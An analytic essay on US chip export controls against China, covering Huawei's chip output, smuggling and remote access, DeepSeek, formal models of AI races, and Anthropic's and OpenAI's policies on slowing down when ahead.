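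The size of individual sites also matters for training. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

#### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million, which are on average almost seven times as fast. Huawei's production therefore comes to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Nvidia's 2026 sales alone would exceed ChinaTalk's count of the world's entire stock of AI compute. For the next few years, who may buy Nvidia's chips will affect the ratio of American to Chinese compute far more than anything Huawei does.

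Huawei faces two limits, and American rules contribute to both. One is manufacturing, because SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei can compensate by using larger pieces of silicon, or more of them in each chip, but then more chips come out defective.

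The other limit is high-bandwidth memory, and in 2026 it is the tighter one. Epoch AI's estimate of where the memory comes from explains why:

- About 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory, which suits only part of the work of inference.
- Another 430,000 use foreign memory, from a stockpile that Huawei had built up by the end of 2024 and from smuggling in 2025.
- Chinese manufacturers supply enough high-bandwidth memory for about 240,000.
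- Newly smuggled memory goes into about 80,000.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, assumed much faster growth, to four million Huawei chips in 2027, and still estimated Huawei's output at only 2 percent of Nvidia's that year.

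Comparing chips by arithmetic speed somewhat understates how well Huawei's chips can run models, which also depends on memory speed. If Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, it will match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its customers get less performance from each chip than the specifications suggest.

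### How the controls leak

#### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China up to the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. ChinaTalk's lower median, 452,000, combines an estimate by the think tank CNAS that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 with a simulation for 2025. The simulation gave 240,000 H100e, which ChinaTalk raised to 312,000 after news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Because one court case changed it by 30 percent, the 2025 estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

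Trade statistics provide a partial check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI thinks the gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggled chips. Its median estimate of smuggled chips is worth about $10 billion at $15,000 per H100e, which is roughly what buyers pay for that much speed in Nvidia's newer chips. Amodei expected an amount that large to be hard to hide, which may have been too optimistic.

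#### Remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies mostly did not need a US licence to rent chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about a million H100e this way, more than from any other source, largely in Southeast Asia. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in the Malaysian state of Johor. Another estimate, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, which mainly reflects how little is known outside the cloud companies.

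Zakaria doubts that rented chips are much use for training large models, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This seems wrong, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the same data centre. One of his readers suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

#### Purchases before and between the rules

Each new rule came with enough warning, or left a wide enough gap, for Chinese companies to stock up. Between the rules of October 2022 and October 2023, they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, by ChinaTalk's figures. After that they turned to the H20. Huawei also stockpiled parts, including memory. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Stockpiling delays a rule's effect but doesn't cancel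 it, since stocks run out and chips age. A rule's effect in its first year or two is therefore a poor guide to its effect later.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. A company that can ask a stronger model millions of questions gains some of the benefit of the compute behind that model without owning the chips. Chip controls do not prevent this. The blogger thezvi calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for its weak results on cyber exploits. Outsiders cannot see what a company trained its model on, so they do not know how many months it gains from distillation.

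Unlike the other leaks, distillation depends on the leader. A follower can use it to catch up but hardly to overtake, and if American companies stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese companies would have nothing better to copy. A pause that also kept new models off the market might therefore shrink the American lead less than a simple calculation suggests.

### Would the gap exist without the controls?

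#### The dispute over DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step and came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and had reported that V3's final training run used 2,048 H800s and cost about $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. According to King's College London, DeepSeek showed that Chinese companies could innovate around the controls with far fewer resources, but it could also draw on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the rules tightened.

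The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, the staff or the purchase of the chips. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which he valued at about $1 billion. He guessed that algorithmic progress was fourfold a year, and thought that at this rate one should expect roughly what DeepSeek achieved, a model that matched American ones from seven to ten months earlier for somewhat less money.

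Epoch AI's data mostly support him on this. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a fifth of the computation used for GPT-4, yet it scored 139 on the index to GPT-4's 126. R1 came out almost two years later, and by then American developers had better algorithms too. R1 also appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 did not fully catch up on an independent coding benchmark.

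The episode is weak evidence for or against the controls. DeepSeek's success with H800s mainly confirms that the 2022 rule had a loophole, which BIS had closed by then. It provides little evidence about what happens when Chinese companies can't buy such chips for several years.

#### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek said in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had used less computation in training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on the Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute and left little for research.

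These statements deserve some weight, partly because the Chinese government would rather hear that Chinese chips are good enough. But a shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker model, and every AI company says it needs more chips.

The size of the training runs points the same way. Epoch AI estimates that nearly all the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025, from four companies, were trained with between 3.4 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Its estimate for Grok 3, an American model from February 2025, is about 80 times as high. A chip shortage would produce this pattern, but it isn't the only possible explanation. OpenAI had plenty of chips and used about as much computation to train gpt-oss-120b as Alibaba did for Qwen3, presumably because it wanted a small model that was cheap to run.

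#### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected home market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 86 percent of the country's AI chip market by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

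The controls on chips probably raised demand for Huawei's products. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, so many of Huawei's customers would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But China was spending heavily on its own chip industry well before 2022, and some of this growth would have come anyway. The controls on tools and memory, by contrast, limit how many chips Huawei can make, regardless of demand. SemiAnalysis also expected memory to limit Huawei's production. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, more demand gives it little except money to invest.

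Even if the critics are right about Huawei, China has less compute with the controls than without them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall to less than four. The critics' argument is stronger for the 2030s, when a chip industry that developed without Nvidia might supply China, and perhaps other countries, with chips that American rules could not restrict.

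#### Separating the controls from other causes

The controls explain a good part of the compute gap. The case that they explain the gap between models is weaker, for three reasons.

Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it has no baseline from before the controls. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before October 2022, and Chinese companies could buy H800s for a year after that, but they did not surpass GPT-4 until May 2024. The widest gap on record therefore arose when the controls restricted China least. The gap, measured in months, shrank as BIS tightened the rules.

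China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so even without controls, American companies could have bought many more chips than Chinese companies.

France has unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, but the French model Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, while an Alibaba model from the week before scored 139. Access to chips is not enough to keep up. China, with its large companies and many engineers, might have done much better than France with the same access, but nobody can observe that case.

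If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the fourfold advantage in IFP's export case equals a lead of about six months, and the 31-fold advantage about 15. By this rough calculation, controls without any leaks might lengthen the lead by up to nine months once several years of new chips had replaced the old stock. The actual controls leak a lot, so they have probably added much less so far.

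Better evidence would come from sudden changes in supply. If a lack of chips is holding Chinese developers back, their training runs should grow within a year or so of a large legal purchase, and the gap should narrow some months later. Companies with big clusters abroad, such as ByteDance, should also do better than equally skilled ones without them. Prices would also be useful evidence, since Chinese buyers will pay far more than the normal price for smuggled or rented chips only if they are short of them. The remote access rule of November 2026 could be the cleanest test yet. If BIS refuses most licences and enforces the rule, Chinese companies will lose up to a third of their compute while their money, engineers and algorithms stay the same.

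## Would the leader use its lead to slow down?

A lead lets a developer slow down, but the developer still has to want to. Economists and political scientists have studied this with formal models of races, in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up for speed. In most of these models, a leader with a comfortable gap takes fewer risks. However, the models assume that competition is the only reason anyone hurries. In the best-known model, the gap that matters is between the leader and its nearest rival, and a leading American company's nearest rival is probably another American company.

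### The gap in the simplest model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard starting point. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins.

The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A safety level of 0.7 therefore means a 30 percent chance of disaster. The losers' choices do not affect this chance.

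A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins safely, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 for the leader and 1.2 for the follower. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its speed would be 1.0, and the follower could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2. The follower would then cause a disaster about four times in five. It would accept that risk because, with enmity at 1, it values the leader's victory at zero, the same as a disaster. The leader foresees this and lowers its safety level to 0.3, the size of its capability lead. Its speed is now 1.2, which the follower could match only by taking no precautions at all. The follower gives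 up, and the leader wins with a 70 percent risk of disaster.

The general rule follows from the follower's choice. Call the leader's safety s and the gap Δ. By just overtaking the leader, the follower gets s − Δ. By letting the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to stay behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity.

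| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In its simplest form, the lead-time argument is that if export controls double the gap, the leader can maintain twice as much safety. Halving the enmity has the same effect, so the model supports trying to build trust as much as trying to hold a rival back.

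#### More teams, and what they know

Armstrong and his co-authors also work out the average risk over all the capabilities that chance might produce. They compare three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. For µ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
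|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger rises because the gap between the best two teams tends to be smaller in a larger field. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than skimping on safety (a high µ). Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

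In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, though real companies can hardly avoid knowing theirs. Whether also knowing their rivals' capabilities lowers the risk depends on the enmity between teams. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 percent if each team knows both capabilities and 56 percent if each knows only its own.

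The model's main weakness on the question of motives is that it assumes the answer. In the model, a team with no rivals always chooses full safety, because speed is valuable to it only as a way of winning. The model can therefore show how competition makes a careful developer less careful, but not whether real developers would be careful without rivals, which Karnofsky doubts.

### A follower that can still win

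The simple model assumes that the fastest team always wins, so a follower that is far enough behind gives up, and a wider gap never makes the race less safe. Two later models drop that assumption.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and the faster one is more likely to win but not certain to. The size of its advantage depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. If one state's speed is 0.3 higher than the other's, it wins 57 percent of the time at m = 1, 86 percent at m = 6 and almost always at m = 20. When m is low, luck plays a large part and giving up safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so both states are careful. As m grows, the leader's choice approaches the same rule as before, the gap divided by the enmity.

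They find that learning about a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. If each state knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take the most risks, since they have to assume they are behind. In their main numerical example, open information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. A large lead therefore calms a race most when both sides can see it. Public test scores help with that, although they don't cover unreleased models.

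In an extension of the model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. That seems closer to AI, where a system some months behind the best one can still do a lot of damage. Each state then benefits from the other's precautions and is tempted to take fewer of its own. If their safety choices affect the risk equally, the enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's choice mattered (provided it would have chosen less than full safety in that case). A lead is then worth less, because the leader controls only part of the danger.

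#### When a gap is worse than a tie

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe go further in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) and find conditions under which a gap is more dangerous than a tie. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and in every period each state decides whether to deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a high risk of disaster. The risk is low if it deploys a weaker version, and there is none once it has fully mastered the technology.

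A state that is behind has only the weak version, and doesn't understand it well. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful that it now understands better. Catching up can therefore make it safer. Whether it would gamble while it is behind depends on the enmity multiplied by the chance that its inferior technology decides the race:

- If this product is very low, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and nobody causes a disaster.
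- In a middle range, the laggard waits unless it catches up. A gap is then safer than a tie.
- If the product is high, the laggard deploys at once, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The leader may respond by taking more risks itself, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

The worst opponent in this model is hostile and behind but still good enough to have a chance of winning. If it falls much further behind, it stops trying.

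China looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one. Its models are months behind, and it gets large amounts of compute despite the controls. If the enmity is high enough, leaky controls could leave it in the range where it has the strongest reason to cut corners on safety. Either tighter controls or no controls might then lower the risk. But this result depends on the prize going to whoever deploys first, even if it was behind, and it is unclear whether AI works like that. Stafford and his co-authors warn against drawing general advice about widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may be the better option.

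Their model also suggests that a leader who uses its lead for safety work can increase the danger, if the work makes a system just safe enough that states choose to deploy it. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Above 17 percent the laggard holds back, and above about 20 percent the leader does too. Research that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy, and the overall danger would rise.

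A larger danger doesn't necessarily make competitors more careful either. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. The catastrophe would hit all of them, so a player who expects its rival to deploy anyway can't escape it by waiting and only gives up the prize. A lead changes this calculation only if the follower can't build the same thing soon. Otherwise, the leader's restraint delays the disaster by a few months, and the follower causes it instead.

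### Two leads that nobody used

In a few historical cases, a country discovered that it was well ahead, and two from the mid-twentieth century give little reason to hope that a leader would slow down.

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, when it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount this episode to show how a state that thinks it is behind takes risks. The aftermath is at least as relevant to the lead-time argument, because the United States kept building after it knew that it led ten to one, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

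The atomic bomb is a closer parallel, since it was a race to invent something. The American project began largely out of fear that Germany would build one first, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American work continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is usually named as the only scientist who left the project because Germany was not close to building one.

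In both cases, the government had obvious reasons not to slow down. The United States was still at war with Japan in 1944, and a missile stockpile is meant to deter an enemy, which a lead of ten to one may not do if the enemy is building too. Two cases also can't establish a rule. Still, each time the government started racing because it feared a rival, and when that fear turned out to be mistaken, it found other reasons to continue. An AI company with customers, investors and a valuation to defend could easily find such reasons too.

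### What companies have promised

Anthropic has put a version of the lead-time argument into its own rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company, whatever other developers did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed to change this commitment, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others did not make similar ones, but had given many people the impression that it could not.

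Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 24 February 2026, makes the promise to delay depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
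| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No specific promise to delay |

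The list doesn't cover the case in the last row, which is the race that people who worry about safety fear most. "Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. In the February version, it means a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, which Anthropic currently tests only in AI research. The promise to use a lead therefore applies late, roughly when AI systems start to do much of the work of building their successors. Aschenbrenner would want to use a lead at that point, but that is also when a lead of a given size may last the fewest months.

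Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, mentions another justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could have required very costly safeguards or a pause.

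The new policy creates a similar temptation. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and the clause does not define "significant" in months or any other unit. A company that doesn't want to delay can simply judge the evidence unclear. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. This is the private-information case from the models, in which companies can't see how far apart they are. Under the policy, that uncertainty releases the leader from its promise.

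The February version does require explicit approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the company's case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway. Anthropic also clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and the July version adds that it would "strongly consider" one even in cases its promises do not cover. That statement of good intentions is worth something, but nobody can hold the company to it.

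OpenAI made its safeguards depend on rivals earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic promises more caution when it is ahead, while OpenAI reserved the right to be less cautious if a rival is careless. In both policies, competitors influence how careful the company is, as the models would predict.

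These policies are better evidence for the premise than the historical cases, because they come from the companies that would have to slow down. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has said in writing that it would use a significant lead for safety, and that it will not promise caution without one. If Anthropic means this, a longer lead would make at least one company more cautious. It is much harder to say the same of the others. The argument works only if whichever company is in front behaves this way, and chip controls do nothing to help the most careful company take the lead.

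### The nearest rival is American

Anthropic's promise to delay refers to any competitor and does not mention China. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, the company writes that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute because of both innovation and American export controls. But a lead over China does not trigger the promise if a US company such as OpenAI is only weeks behind.

The most serious objection to the premise about motives is that the leader may have close rivals at home. Suppose one American company has a capability of 1.5, another has 1.4, and the best Chinese company has 0.9, with an enmity of 1 between all of them. Under the rule from *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1, because the second American company is 0.1 behind. If better export controls then push the Chinese company down to 0.3, the leader's safety level stays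 at 0.1, because its closest rival is still the other American company.

The example assumes that American companies dislike losing to each other as much as they dislike losing to China, which may be wrong. If the enmity between them is only 0.2, the second American company leaves the leader alone up to a safety level of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The Chinese company, 0.6 behind and with an enmity of 1, would tolerate 0.6. The American rival still sets the limit, but only just. If weaker controls let the Chinese company reach 1.2, it would tolerate only 0.3, and China would set the limit instead. (Armstrong and his co-authors use a single level of enmity for all teams, so this is a rough extension of their rule.)

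The controls can therefore help even without domestic coordination, provided that American developers mind losing to one another much less than losing to China. Some of their staff probably do feel that way, but it is less plausible that the companies do as businesses. A developer that falls behind loses customers, staff and investors to the American company that overtook it, and its shareholders would care little that the winner was American.

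#### Binding all the American companies

The usual reply is that someone could hold back all the American companies at once. In the example, if the two American companies had to keep the same pace, the leader would be racing only the Chinese company. The gap that matters would rise from 0.1 to 0.6, and so would the level of safety the leader could choose without falling behind. The controls would then work as their supporters hope, because the leader could be more cautious the further China fell behind. On this view, chip controls and domestic regulation are both necessary, because American companies would mostly not use their lead over China to slow down unless regulation made them, and regulating them without that lead would let China win the race.

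Amodei's single law for all the Western companies would do this, and Anthropic's policy is similar. In the July version, the company says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough. It says national regulators in this role should try to agree on standards across countries to avoid a race to the bottom. In the shorter term, it suggests that independent auditors or standards bodies could do some of the work by voluntary agreement.

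In September 2026 Amodei returned to the subject in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

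Evaluators inside a company could tell its competitors whether it was slowing down as promised, and without that knowledge no company has much reason to keep its own promise. But evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, and the two companies promised only to accept them, which is much easier than promising to slow down. If the two did agree to slow down, other American developers could still overtake them both. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also violate American antitrust law unless the government approved it.

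Mergers would also reduce the number of racers, and Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging them. Going from five teams to two cuts the risk in the table above from 67 to 42 percent when every team has full information. It would also concentrate a great deal of power in very few teams, which their model does not account for.

A law would prevent holdouts, but the argument would then depend on the government's motives instead of the companies'. Officials would have to prefer caution to a bigger lead over a country they regard as their main rival. In both the missile and atomic bomb cases, it was a government that kept going. Amodei's own complaint that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals does not suggest that they were waiting for a longer lead before acting.

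Congress would probably need longer than the few months of the American lead to pass a law requiring developers to delay, and the government would then have to learn how to enforce it. The controls could therefore give developers more time for safety only if the government had the power to hold all American developers back before that power was needed.

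## Do the controls make a race worse or an agreement harder?

The lead-time argument assumes China will try equally hard whatever the United States does. Critics think the controls will make China try harder, by persuading its government that AI is decisive and giving it a reason to hurry, and will make it less willing to agree on limits. Defenders reply that the controls give Washington something to trade, and that inspectors could check a limit on AI training because so few factories make the chips. By late November 2026, the controls had not stopped the two governments from talking about AI safety, but Washington had not obtained a safety commitment in exchange for them.

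### The case against the controls

#### Is China racing?

Much of the case depends on what China is trying to do. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, argues that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) any time soon. The government mainly wants companies to use AI throughout the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project would need.

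If that is right, American policy could start the race it is supposed to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* concludes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He fears that the story will come true because people believe it. If the Chinese government sees the United States give up billions of dollars in sales to deny it chips, it will probably conclude that the chips matter. It may then spend more on its own chips and on larger models, and give its developers less time for testing.

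Amodei now supports the controls, but in 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The technology analyst Paul Triolo recalls the remark in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Babic and Wong (2026) complain that Anthropic emphasises safety at home while Amodei stokes the idea of an arms race abroad.

Most of this evidence, however, is about what Americans say and only indirectly about chips. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. The US government could drop that language and keep the controls. It could also drop the controls and keep the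 language, and it went partway when it let Nvidia sell the H200 to China while still talking about winning the race. Rendall and colleagues themselves take the loosening of the controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

If China isn't racing, the controls may be part of the reason. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. If she is right, selling them many more chips would make that bet more attractive, and the critics' best evidence that China is not racing would also be evidence that the controls work.

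#### How much trust restraint needs

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs of people who want to race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. It accepts those beliefs for the sake of argument: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care most about their own survival. But a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a motive to attack first. A system able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and if they kept control, they could use it to overthrow their own government.

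Katzke and Futerman model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (By the usual convention, their table has the last two numbers reversed, but their text makes the meaning clear.) If p is the probability that the other country holds back, a country gets 10p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by racing. Holding back is therefore better if p is above 1/9, about 11 percent. They conclude that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

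The required trust is so low because they assume that a country gains very little by racing alone:

| Payoff for racing alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 50% |
| more than 10 | no amount is enough |

In the last row, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the other side does. So someone who thinks a country could control superintelligence and would gain enormously from having it alone can reject the conclusion without contradiction. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the shared premise that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. If there is no such advantage, both countries have less reason to race or to fear each other, and the arguments for and against the controls both weaken.

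Chip controls could both reduce trust and increase it. Beijing will see them as a sign that Washington means to win, and so will expect less restraint. But they also make it safer for Washington to hold back. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds its own. If the controls cut the 20 percent to 5, the same reasoning would lead the government to wait.

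China gets no such reassurance, since it would have to trust a rival with about five times as much compute, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An agreement needs both countries to hold back, so the controls help to reach one only if they reassure the US more than they alarm China.

Katzke and Futerman don't oppose export controls. They think the United States can pursue its older aim of staying ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. Beijing may find the two hard to tell apart, because both require the same chips.

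Tegmark's objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion* applies however China reacts. He argues that nobody knows how to control AGI, so a country gains nothing by building it first. Each government would therefore have a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building it, whatever the other did. On this view, a lead isn't worth much unless the country that has it uses it to stop.

#### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which the Chinese government claims as its territory. The controls could make a war over the island more likely in two ways.

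A war over Taiwan would stop TSMC's production. China has less to lose from that if the controls already deny its companies TSMC's best chips, and the war would then hurt American developers much more than Chinese ones. Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group similarly expects a cornered China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

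The first danger is limited because Chinese companies still buy many less advanced chips from TSMC. Triolo's scenario depends less on export controls than he suggests, because American developers would need Taiwan's factories even if Nvidia could sell freely to China. Beijing would therefore have the same target and much the same motive.

Stopping TSMC would also do little to close the gap quickly. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimate that the United States has roughly 14 million H100e and that China can use about 2.8 million. At Huawei's expected 2026 output of 880,000 a year, China would need about 13 years to catch up even if the United States received no new chips. Huawei will probably make more in later years, which would shorten that time, but the main effect of an attack would be to stop the gap from growing. A government that thought its rival was one generation of chips away from superintelligence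 might still consider that worth a war.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would attack to prevent this. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. The controls probably add only a little to that danger, which has much older causes. Even a small increase in the chance of such a war is serious, though, and people who support the controls for safety reasons rarely take it into account.

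#### Less cooperation

Triolo argues that American policy has blocked progress towards an international system for AI safety, because no rules can be global without China. For example, governments left Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, and BIS put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, as The Wire China notes. Both decisions make it harder for safety researchers in the two countries to work together.

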